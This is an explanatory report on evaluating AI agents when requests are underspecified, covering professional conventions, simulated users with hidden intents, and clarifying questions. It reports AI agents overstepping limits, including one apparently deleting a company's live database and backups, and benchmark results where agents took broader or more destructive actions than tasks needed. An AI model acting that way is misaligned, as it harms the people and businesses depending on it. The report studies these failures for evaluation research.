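Suppose a manager asks, "Did complaints get worse last quarter?" and several AI analysts send back different answers. Before comparing the answers, the judge has to decide which quantity they should estimate. If complaints rose by 8% and orders rose by 20%, complaints per order fell by 10%. The total number of complaints is useful for deciding how many people should answer them, and the rate per order is useful for deciding whether the service has declined. Averaging the two changes would be meaningless because they measure different things.

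The judge then rules out analyses that are invalid for that quantity, such as one that counts some complaints twice or reports figures its code never produced. The judge should write down the grounds for exclusion before looking at the results, to avoid finding faults only in unwelcome answers. Balaji and colleagues recommend examining individual choices as well as whole analyses, because a single bad step can otherwise disqualify work that is mostly sound.

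The rest should be reported as a distribution, with the size and uncertainty of each estimate, because a count of verdicts can make the disagreement look worse than it is. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) accept in *Reply to Mathur et al* that many-analyst studies should pay more attention to effect sizes and confidence intervals. In the football study, 22 of the 29 odds ratios lay between 1.10 and 1.48, even though the teams' verdicts split twenty to nine. The largest odds ratio had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, which makes it almost uninformative.

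The share of runs that reach a conclusion depends on which models and prompts produced them, so it is not the probability that the conclusion is true. If 70% of runs find that complaints got worse, adding fifty runs from another model could change that figure. The judge should therefore report the results for each model and prompt separately. The total number of runs also matters, because someone could run a hundred analyses and show the judge only the most convenient one, which might itself be valid. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose their exact prompts along with their code and data.

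The judge can vary the choices one at a time, as with the gaps in an instruction, to find out which ones make the results differ. The judge should name any choice that reverses the answer, so that the manager can decide which option to use.

None of this helps if the judge chose the wrong quantity to measure at the start. An analysis of the number of complaints could use the right records, make no mistakes and pass every audit, and still lead a manager who cares about service quality to conclude wrongly that quality had declined. A hundred more runs would produce the same 8% rise, because each would also count complaints.

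Sometimes the data can't answer the question that people care about. The 486 football models give very similar results, but Auspurg and Brüderl doubt that those results show racial bias. The records don't include each player's minutes on the pitch or how often he committed fouls, and fairly small differences in such things could explain the whole effect. The models do reliably estimate something else, the difference in red cards after adjusting for whatever the sports statistics company happened to record.

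## Filling gaps from professional convention and default rules

A manager who asks for a summary of last quarter's complaints doesn't mention that the figures should add up, or that the system shouldn't email the customers to apologise. A competent reader fills most such gaps without noticing. An evaluator has to fill them too, because otherwise the list of open questions about any request would never end.

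The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how people fill such gaps, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which means being truthful, relevant and clear, and giving as much information as listeners need and no more. In one of his examples, a driver who has run out of petrol tells a passer-by, who replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but the reply would be useless if they thought it was shut, so the driver concludes that it is probably open.

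The same reasoning applies to the complaints request. Mentioning the meeting would be irrelevant unless it affected the summary, so the summary should suit busy people with decisions to make. The manager didn't specify a format, and would have if they wanted an unusual one, so the reader uses the usual one. These inferences are only defaults, and the manager can cancel any of them with a few extra words.

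Inferring intent from silence is risky if the writer and the reader have different ideas of what is usual, or if the writer never thought about the matter. The developer who forgot about visas, for example, wasn't relying on any idea of what a trip adviser normally does. But sometimes the reader should follow a convention that the writer has never heard of. A manager who has never run a complaints team may not know that analysts remove duplicate records, but still relies on them to do it.

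### What counts as usual

Some conventions belong to a whole profession, or to office work in general. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks that professionals based on their own work, and found that many of GPT-5's failures were obvious formatting errors. The researchers wrote a general prompt telling the model to turn each page into an image and check for cut-off or overlapping text, make charts large enough to read, and use standard file types. Few clients would think to ask for any of this. With the prompt, serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred the model's work five percentage points more often.

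Other conventions are specific to one organisation. The complaints team may always put the trend chart at the top, or count a parcel left in the rain as a courier problem rather than damaged goods. An outside expert wouldn't know this, but an agent with access to a few old reports would find it if it thought to look. Where the organisation's convention differs from the profession's, the agent should normally follow the organisation's, because the people reading the summary will compare it with the last one.

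People also rarely state limits on what a system may do while carrying out a task, because breaking them seems unthinkable. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an incident at the software company PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working in a test environment deleted the company's live database and backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that depended on them. The instruction hadn't confined the agent to the test environment, but no engineer would have read it as permission to touch anything else.

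### Two experts, one brief

People in the same field can have different conventions. Suppose the manager asks, "How long did we take to resolve complaints last quarter?" The team received 1,240 complaints during the quarter and closed 1,000 of them in an average of six days. It also closed 250 older complaints, which took an average of 66 days.

One analyst counts every complaint that the team closed during the quarter and reports an average of 18 days:

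(1,000 × 6 + 250 × 66) / 1,250 = 18

A colleague follows only the complaints that arrived during the quarter, and reports six days, with 240 complaints still open.

Both ways of counting are defensible. Counting by closing date eventually includes slow cases, but it makes the team look worst in the quarter when it clears its backlog. Counting by arrival date describes what happened to last quarter's customers, but the average leaves out complaints that are still open, which may turn out to be the slowest. A judge trained in one convention could easily take the other analyst's number for a mistake.

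If the team's earlier reports all used closing dates, the judge should apply that convention. If there are no earlier reports, the judge should accept either number as long as the analyst explains how they got it. An answer of "six days" that doesn't mention the 240 open complaints is misleading under either convention.

### How much detail professionals expect

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the professionals who wrote them had 14 years of experience on average. Graders from the same occupations rated about 89% of the tasks well specified, about 8% underspecified, and the rest too detailed.

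The benchmark does not show that underspecification is rare in professional work. "Well specified" meant that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as people would expect in real life, which is a weaker standard than settling which results count as correct. An accountant may fill a gap out of habit without noticing it. Reviewers had also worked on every task beforehand, checking among other things that another member of the occupation could complete it from the context provided. The benchmark excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people, so it leaves out much of the work where unstated conventions matter most.

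Even on these tidy tasks, experts who graded the same piece of work agreed only 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of them calls a tie. Choosing a winner by coin flip would give 50%. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in taste, since the graders also considered style and appearance.

Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on prompts cut to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the context. The paper shows the size of the drop in a chart but doesn't state it as a number. The experiment also used an earlier version of the task set, so its results can't be compared directly with the benchmark's main scores.

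The paper reports no attempts by professionals at the short prompts, so its results can't show how much of GPT-5's drop came from not knowing the conventions and how much from requirements nobody could have known without the full prompt. An experienced accountant would probably find the right spreadsheet without being told where it was, but might still guess the wrong format.

### Tests built on unstated requirements

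In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 scenarios around requirements that users expect but don't state. In each scenario, the agent can explore a simulated iPhone but can't ask the user anything. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. To pass, the agent has to connect the AirPods, combine the left and right channels, centre the volume balance (which starts well to the right), and make sure the podcast is still playing at the end.

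The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios and an average of 72.7% of the requirements in each one. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5% of the scenarios and Gemini 3 Pro passed 38.5%. The version of *Implicit Intelligence* listed for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, has the same top score, so these results are for models that were available early in the year. Letting the models think for longer made little difference. In the 156 partly successful runs that the researchers examined, agents often acted without first checking things like the calendar or existing settings. That looks more like a failure to investigate than ignorance of what people want.

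Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the 48.3% doesn't estimate how often models succeed on everyday requests. They also had two experts check each scenario, partly to remove requirements that were just its author's quirks.

This is a sensible precaution, but the AirPods scenario suggests that some debatable requirements remained. The phone's volume balance is an accessibility setting, and someone who hears better in one ear may have moved it on purpose. An agent that left it alone and told the user about it would fail, although that seems reasonable. The scoring also doesn't require the agent to restore the settings afterwards, which the user might care about more.

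Ji and colleagues studied unstated limits on action with UnderSpecBench, a benchmark for DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. It has 69 kinds of task, each worded in 32 ways. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and how much damage a mistake could do, but the correct action stays the same. An agent oversteps if it changes the wrong thing or does something broader or more destructive than the task needs.

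The researchers tested five combinations of model and agent software, with confirmation prompts switched off. Depending on the combination, the agent overstepped in 56% to 68% of the runs in which it acted. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this range for all runs, but the correct range is 27% to 46%, because agents often stopped without acting. Claude Code running Haiku 4.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek-v4 both overstepped in about 56% of the runs in which they acted. But the DeepSeek agent acted in 83% of its runs and the Haiku agent in only 48%, so the DeepSeek agent overstepped much more often across all runs.

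Vague targets caused the most trouble. When the instruction named the exact target, 68% of the runs in which agents acted were fully correct. This fell to 9% with the vaguest wording, such as "the old one" when several things fit that description. No professional convention determines which old code branch a user has in mind, so knowing the conventions wouldn't have helped much, and the agent needed to ask.

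Convention should have helped more in the other cases. Engineers generally expect each other to use the narrowest command that will do the job, but even when the target was named exactly, agents went beyond the necessary scope in 31% of the runs in which they acted. Engineers are also more careful when a mistake would affect other people and can't be undone. The agents acted almost as often in these high-stakes runs (64.0%) as in low-stakes ones (65.5%).

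Ji and colleagues admit that the "minimal scope" of a few tasks is debatable, so some of these violations may be defensible choices. Two of the three models, Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were small and inexpensive, so the results may be weak evidence about the strongest agents now in use.

### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies also publish default rules for unclear requests. OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgment about what their instructions don't cover. The new version is organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, care,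 includes following relevant social and professional norms.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the spec with the old one. The model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, it should try to cover all the possibilities, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. OpenAI also warns against too much guessing, because a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for the user's.

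Covering all the possibilities is good advice for a report, since one page can often include both figures and cases, but it is less useful for actions, because an agent can't both delete a file and keep it. In an earlier version (27 October 2025), OpenAI gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. It told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions as appropriate. The new version still has a rule about controlling and communicating side effects, but Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved it to a level that users can override.

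Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly advises Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, read it "neither too literally nor too liberally", and ask when something is genuinely ambiguous. Anthropic also suggests that Claude consider what a conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as more concerned with character, but the practical difference is probably small for a request like the complaints summary.

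A judge can use either document to decide whether a model behaved reasonably given what it knew, but not whether the manager wanted recommendations. Models applying the same written rules can still disagree. Both companies refer their models to professional standards, but someone still has to find out what those standards are.

### Writing the conventions down

An evaluator can identify professional conventions by asking practitioners. It is best to ask them separately, because in a meeting people tend to defer to the most senior person's habits, and before they have seen the work, so that nobody invents a rule to justify liking or disliking it.

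Each practitioner reads the brief and lists what they would expect from the result that the brief doesn't mention, and anything the system might do that would alarm them. The evaluator combines the lists and sends them back, and each practitioner marks every item as required, optional or wrong. This second round is necessary because people tend to leave out whatever they find most obvious. If only two of six practitioners mention that the summary should give its dates, the other four may well agree.

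For the complaints summary, the replies from six practitioners might look like this (the numbers are constructed):

| Possible convention | Required | Optional | Wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the dates covered | 6 | 0 | 0 | Default |
| Compare with the previous quarter | 5 | 1 | 0 | Default |
| Measure resolution time by closing date | 1 | 4 | 1 | Open: accept any stated method |
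| Recommend actions | 3 | 0 | 3 | Open: depends on the manager |

The last two rows are both open. Most practitioners would accept either way of measuring resolution time, so the judge can too. But they are firmly divided about recommendations. Half expect them and half think an analyst should not make them, so only the manager can settle the question.

Irreversible actions call for a stricter rule. If even one practitioner says that the system should never contact customers without permission, the evaluator should treat doing so as off limits. A mistaken email to 1,240 angry customers does more harm than the short delay caused by a needless restriction.

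Six people is a small sample. If a fifth of all practitioners rejected some convention, six chosen at random would include no dissenters about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). With twelve, that falls to about 7%. The evaluator should therefore record how many people they asked and where those people work, and be willing to revise a default when somebody objects.

### Whose habits become the standard

One objection to this procedure is that it makes one group's habits the standard for everyone. The experts who worked on GDPval had worked for employers such as Goldman Sachs, Boeing and Google, and what they consider a proper report may be far too elaborate for a charity with two staff. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that their scenarios reflect their own perspectives and may not represent what people of other cultures, ages or technical backgrounds expect. A fixed list of conventions can also penalise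 work that is better than usual because it departs from them.

These are good reasons to choose the practitioners carefully, to let an explicit instruction override any default, and to let the work depart from a convention if it explains why and the judge considers the explanation. But they aren't good reasons to leave the conventions unwritten, because a judge without a list will still apply conventions, most likely their own, that nobody else can see or challenge.

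A harder problem is that a whole profession can share a habit that suits its members better than the people they serve. Complaints teams might all count a complaint as resolved when they send a reply, while customers count it as resolved when the refund arrives. Asking sixty practitioners instead of six would not reveal this difference, because they would all agree on the first definition. The evaluator should therefore also ask some customers and some leaders who read the summaries.

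## Using simulated users with a hidden intent as the reference

Professional conventions don't show whether this manager wanted figures or cases. Asking the manager would settle it, but a benchmark needs hundreds of conversations, and every model tested has to face the same person wanting the same thing. Researchers therefore often choose the intent themselves and have a language model play a user with that intent.

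The researchers start with a fully specified task. In a constructed version of the complaints example, this could be "Describe three complaints from last quarter that show what went wrong for the customer, on one page, without names, for the leadership meeting." They keep this specification as the reference intent and hide it from the model being tested. Then they write a vaguer opening request, here the manager's original sentence, and give the full specification to a second model, the simulated user, with instructions to reveal details only when asked. If the tested model asks whether the manager wants figures or cases, the simulated user replies "Cases". If the tested model sends a page of figures without asking, it fails.

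LHAW's simulated user was built in much the same way, and held the details that Pu and colleagues had deleted. With this design, the evaluator always knows which reading is intended and can repeat the test as needed. But the specification has to cover whatever the model might ask about. If it doesn't mention social media posts, the simulated user has to say it has no preference or make one up, and a made-up preference may differ between runs.

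### Hidden instructions in τ-bench and π-BENCH

The best-known test of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). An agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, with access to a database and a written policy. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees.

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the right result is to return the bottle. The agent passes only if it leaves the database exactly as that return would and its messages include both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

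So that each task would have a single right result, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation, and rewrote it until they saw no ambiguity left. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked the tasks with low success rates. If an instruction left out the payment method, for example, the simulated customer might pick a different one each time, and a correct agent would sometimes fail.

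*π-BENCH* (2026) applies the idea to office work that continues over many sessions. It has 100 tasks, 20 for each of five simulated people, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. The tasks contain 524 hidden intents in total, such as a file-naming convention from an earlier session. Each is supposed to be recoverable, meaning the agent could infer it from earlier work or learn it by asking a specific question.

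The agent either satisfies each hidden intent unprompted, asks about it, or does neither, in which case the simulated user volunteers it. The proactivity score is the share of intents that the agent satisfied or asked about. A separate checklist measures whether the finished work is right. A passive agent can still do well on the checklist because the user eventually supplies every intent the agent missed. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% on the checklist but only 43.1% on proactivity.

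Earlier sessions helped agents work out what the user wanted. When the researchers removed those sessions, three models' proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 percentage points on the affected tasks, and their checklist scores fell by an average of 2.5.

### Finding the intended task among fifteen

A failure on τ-bench could mean that the agent misunderstood the customer or that it understood and then made a mistake. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tested only the understanding. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard mathematical description of choosing actions without seeing everything that matters. Here the state at each turn has three parts:

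state = (hidden specification, user's current intent, conversation so far)

The assistant sees only the conversation. The specification stays fixed while the user's current intent changes. In one shopping task, the specification is a particular toy excavator, and the user starts with "I need something to keep him busy". After each exchange, a language model that can see the specification rewrites the user's intent, moving it towards the excavator only as far as the conversation justifies. Another model plays the user and answers from the current intent alone, so it can reply that it isn't sure yet, as someone still working out what they want might.

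To measure what the assistant had understood, the researchers put the true specification in a list with 14 alternatives. For shopping, these were the top Amazon results for the same kind of product. For GDPval and Terminal-Bench (a set of command-line tasks), a model created them by changing details of the true specification, such as the client's name or the number of training steps. After every turn, the assistant ranked the 15 candidates in a separate thread. The list never entered the conversation, so the assistant couldn't use it to choose its questions. When the assistant declared itself ready, or after 15 turns, its top-ranked candidate counted as its choice. A random guess would be right 6.7% of the time.

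Each task had three possible opening requests. The table shows how often 14 models chose the right candidate, on average.

| Tasks | Vaguest opening | Middle | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22.0% | 24.3% | 27.9% |
| GDPval | 27.6% | 38.7% | 88.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | 32.2% | 41.5% | 78.1% |

The first column shows the paper's headline range of 22–32%. GPT-5.4 typically stopped after one or two turns. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, continued for six to nine turns and did only slightly better, so a long conversation isn't enough if the questions are poor.

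A model that does a task well may still struggle to work out what the task is. With full specifications, all 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on the shopping tasks. But after the vaguest openings, their averages ranged from 0.28 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 means ranking the right product first and 0 means ranking it last.

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of right choices on shopping only slightly, from 15.2% to 23.6%, but it reduced the share of choices that were both confident and wrong from 53% to 19%.

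These models were from early 2026 and ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

### The comparison with people

Dai and colleagues also had 50 people take the assistant's place and question the simulated user. These people chose the right candidate 48% of the time. This figure covers only shopping, with the most specific openings and five products, so it isn't comparable to the 22–32%. On the same five products, the median model scored about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9%.

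The lead over the typical model looks real, but the lead over the best one is 11 points with a standard error of about 9. The comparison also covers only five products. Most models found the right dog treats more often than people did, while almost none found the right travel mug. On the full set of shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-35B chose correctly 54% of the time even with the vaguest openings, but only 29% of the time on these five products.

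People also did worse than every model on the study's other main measure, which gives partial credit for ranking the right product near the top and subtracts a small penalty for each turn. They averaged 0.64, while the models ranged from 0.70 to 1.10. The penalty is too small to explain the gap with the better models, so people who missed the right product must often have ranked it far down. Perhaps they took little care with the lower places.

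When the models were given the people's conversations and asked to choose, the median model scored 49.5%, about twice its score with its own conversations, and eight models beat the people who had asked the questions. On these products, at least, people were better than the models at getting information out of the user, but no better at drawing conclusions from it.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

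This method depends on simulated users behaving like real ones. To check theirs, Dai and colleagues recruited 75 people who each picked an item from their own Amazon purchase history, and compared them with simulated users who wanted the same items. On average across three assistants, the right item ranked first 40.9% of the time with people and 42.0% with simulated users.

The averages are close, but GPT-5.4 scored 50% with people and 37% with simulated users. With only 25 people per assistant, this difference could be chance. GPT-5.4 also kept talking for 10 to 12 turns in this check, compared with one or two in the main experiment, which suggests that the conditions differed. People who have already bought an item know exactly what it is, so the check can't validate the vaguest openings.

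*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time.

The simulators were too easy to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its turns were three words or shorter, compared with 29% for people. In one task, a person returning an air purifier identified himself with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method, and finished in three turns.

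Telling the simulator to act more like a person didn't fix this. With a prompt based on the study's findings, GPT-5-mini became less polite but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that a simulated customer made an agent look worse on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, which were set by running each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. On tasks that had failed all five times, the agent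 succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with American participants. On tasks that had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded in 39.0%.

Some of the first effect probably comes from how the researchers selected the tasks. A task that the agent completes one time in five on average will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some of the "hardest" tasks therefore looked hard only by chance, and would have looked easier in a second set of runs with the same simulator. Chance is a poor explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%, since a second set of runs would, if anything, have moved those tasks up towards the overall average of 68%.

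The sample also had equal numbers of tasks from each level, so the simulated success rate was 50% by design, compared with 45.2% for American participants. The full benchmark has more easy tasks, and on those the simulator consistently overstated success with participants aged 18 to 34. Zhou and colleagues used the full benchmark, which may explain why they mostly saw inflated scores. Together, the studies suggest that simulated users make agents look better on average, with a possible exception for the hardest tasks.

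The true gap may be larger than the one between 63.6% and 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues kept only the human conversations that another model judged to be well role-played, which probably removed many conversations that failed because of the person. When Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users, they blamed the user alone for 62% of the human failures and 40% of the simulated ones. An average also hides differences between people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

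A simulator that lowers scores is not necessarily realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work in which user models trained on real conversations made assistants look much worse, and presents this as evidence of weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden. In the τ-bench study, four specialised simulators also gave lower success rates than people did, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions. One simulator sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

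### What the hidden intent cannot establish

Even a perfectly realistic simulated user would have an intent that the experimenter picked. The researchers could have paired the same opening sentence with a specification for counts and trends, and the page of figures would then have passed. A high score shows that the model found the chosen specification, but it isn't evidence of what managers who type that sentence usually want.

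One check is to show the opening request to people who do that kind of work and ask what they would mean by it. Another is to pair the same request with several hidden specifications and test the model on each. If half the simulated managers want figures and half want cases, a model that always sends figures without asking will be right only half the time.

A strict reference can also mark reasonable work as wrong. The most specific opening for the toy excavator mentions a small child who loves big construction vehicles and gets bored with quiet toys. A noisy dump truck might please the same child, but choosing it counts as a failure. This may partly explain why shopping scores barely rose with clearer openings. In the other two sets, the most specific openings included details such as file names and key numbers, which leave much less room for a second good answer.

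The evaluator can check whether the user said enough to single out one candidate by showing people the finished conversation and the candidates, and asking which ones fit everything the user said. If three fit equally well, even a perfect assistant will choose the "right" one only a third of the time, so an assistant's score should be compared with that maximum.

The same problem affects τ-bench, despite the work on its instructions. The people playing the customer thought 70.6% of the conversations that scored zero had succeeded. They may have missed errors in the database, so their verdicts aren't a perfect standard either, but the share is too large to ignore. Someone should read a sample of the failures and separate work that is wrong under any sensible reading of the instructions from work that merely differs from the reference.

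### Leaks and overconfident users

A simulated user may reveal the hidden intent before the model has done anything to elicit it. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) paired the same agent, GPT-5.5, with seven simulated users on 375 customer service tasks. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulated user. In 24.4% of successful runs, the simulated user had broken its own instructions, most often by revealing information too early. One opened by giving a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to ask for.

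Early disclosure by the simulated user hardly affected the success rate, so the final score can't be used to detect it. But it did change what the test measured, because successful agents made about one fewer tool call when the user had said too much.

A simulated user can also reveal too much in response to a vague question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that a cooperative simulator revealed the next part of its goal when asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" Agents learned during training to ask this repeatedly, so the researchers gave the simulated user a stricter prompt.

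Several checks can catch leaks:

- Write explicit rules for disclosure. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user releases a detail only when a question matches it, and its refusals carry no hints.
- Run the test with an empty conversation. When Dai and colleagues did this, the right candidate came first 3.2% of the time on GDPval and 6.9% on Terminal-Bench, no better than guessing, so the candidate lists themselves weren't giving it away.
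- Run a dummy assistant that only ever asks "Anything else?" and count how many hidden details it collects.
- Have a judge compare each conversation with the simulated user's instructions. This will miss some faults. In 54 phone-support runs, Jain and Sandhu's simulated users failed to take an action that the task required, such as changing a setting on the phone, and 23 of those runs still met every criterion on the judge's list.

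The opposite problem is a simulated user that withholds its hidden intent properly but, when asked, describes it more clearly and reliably than a real person would. A real manager may answer a question about format with "whatever you think", or misremember which quarter the board asked about. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulator to show 13 such behaviours, including incomplete answers to clarifying questions and requirements that change along the way.

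Prompting the simulated user to be vaguer is a poor test of how much missing information matters, because the prompt also changes what the user knows and wants, as *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) points out. That study instead let the simulated user speak normally and replaced some of its sentences with "[inaudible]" before they reached the agent. The user's intent stays the same, so any fall in the agent's success comes from the lost information.

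The best check on the simulator is still a smaller set of conversations with real people, ideally with tasks of their own. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons used people playing a role, and someone reading a user's wishes off a screen knows them about as well as the simulator does. The evaluator should then check whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with the simulator.

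Repeating the test with a simulated user from a different developer is also worthwhile. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulator altered to give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but three existing sets of simulator tests did not detect the change to the simulator. On *π-BENCH*, GPT-5.4 played the user and also had the highest proactivity score of the nine models tested. That may be a coincidence, but only a run with another simulated user could show whether it is.

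## When models should ask, and what their questions change

Unlike a simulated user, a real manager tires of questions, and an agent that asked about every gap in the complaints request would soon be more trouble than help. The agent should ask when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking, including the manager's time and the delay.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose only two readings of the complaints request are left, with a 70% chance that the manager wants figures and a 30% chance that they want cases. Work that fits the right reading scores 1, and anything else scores 0. If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is to send figures, which scores 0.7 on average. With a reliable answer it would always score 1, a gain of 0.3. The agent should ask if the harm from interrupting the manager is less than 0.3 on the same scale.

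Now suppose the manager wants last year's complaint records deleted, and the agent is 70% sure that "last year" means the calendar year. A wrong guess scores −2, because nobody can get the records back. Guessing scores 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 on average, so a reliable answer, which raises the score to 1, is worth 0.9. That is three times what it was worth before, although the agent is just as uncertain.

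If q(work, reading) is again the quality of a piece of work under a reading, and p is the probability of that reading, the general formula is:

value of the answer = Σ p × [best q for that reading] − best single work's Σ p × q(work, reading)

The first term is the average score if the agent learns which reading is intended before it starts. The second is the highest average score that one piece of work can get without that knowledge. Decision theorists call the difference the expected value of perfect information.

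Some gaps aren't worth a question under this rule. Whether to count a handful of social media complaints doesn't change which page is right, so the answer is worth nothing. If a page with both figures and cases would score 0.8 under either reading, learning which reading was intended is worth 0.2 instead of 0.3.

A question is also worth less when the answer is unreliable. If a hurried manager picks the wrong option one time in ten, following the answer scores 0.9, which is 0.2 more than guessing. If the manager is wrong three times in ten, the question is worth nothing, because following the answer scores no better than guessing.

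*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler rule. The agent rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 and must ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. The prompt tells it to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option, which should stop it from asking about matters of taste. But a fixed threshold doesn't account for how much damage a mistake would do. If asking carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent should ask about the summary when its chance of guessing wrong is above 10%, and about the deletion when it is above roughly 3%. Current agents may not make this adjustment on their own, since those that Ji and colleagues tested acted almost as often when the stakes were high as when they were low.

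### Noticing the gap

The rule depends on how accurate the agent's estimates are. An agent that is 95% sure when it should be 70% sure will value the answer at 0.05 instead of 0.3, and won't ask. Even an agent that notices the gap still has to ask a question the user can answer, and then use the reply.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested all three skills on 500 software problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests. GPT-4o reduced each report to a summary that described the general problem without the details needed to fix it. GPT-4o also played the user, who had the full report and knew which files needed changing.

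The researchers tested whether models noticed the missing details by giving them either the full report or the summary and recording whether they asked anything in the first three turns. When the prompt didn't mention questions, models almost never asked any. A neutral prompt told them to ask questions if anything was unclear, and a stronger one told them that their success depended on having all the details. The table shows how often models failed to ask about a summary (missed) and how often they asked about a full report (needless).

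| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The stronger prompt made Sonnet 4 better in both respects, but it made Llama ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek about almost nothing. Qwen never asked. These models are all from 2025 or earlier. The gaps were easy to spot, though, because the summaries kept only about 18% of the words in the full reports. Real unclear reports tend to contain more code and error messages, which could make them look complete.

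A model may also recognise an ambiguity and still not ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. But when simply given the questions, the models nearly always answered, and even the model that asked most often requested clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less. Su and Cardie suspect that training discourages models from asking, because people rate direct answers as more helpful.

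The 60–80% figure is probably too high as a measure of how well the models could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Most of them were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so some of their success came from labelling too many questions ambiguous. Answering may also have been the sensible choice for trivia, where the user can correct a wrong guess with one more message. The researchers sorted replies into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, with no separate category for an answer that covers several readings.

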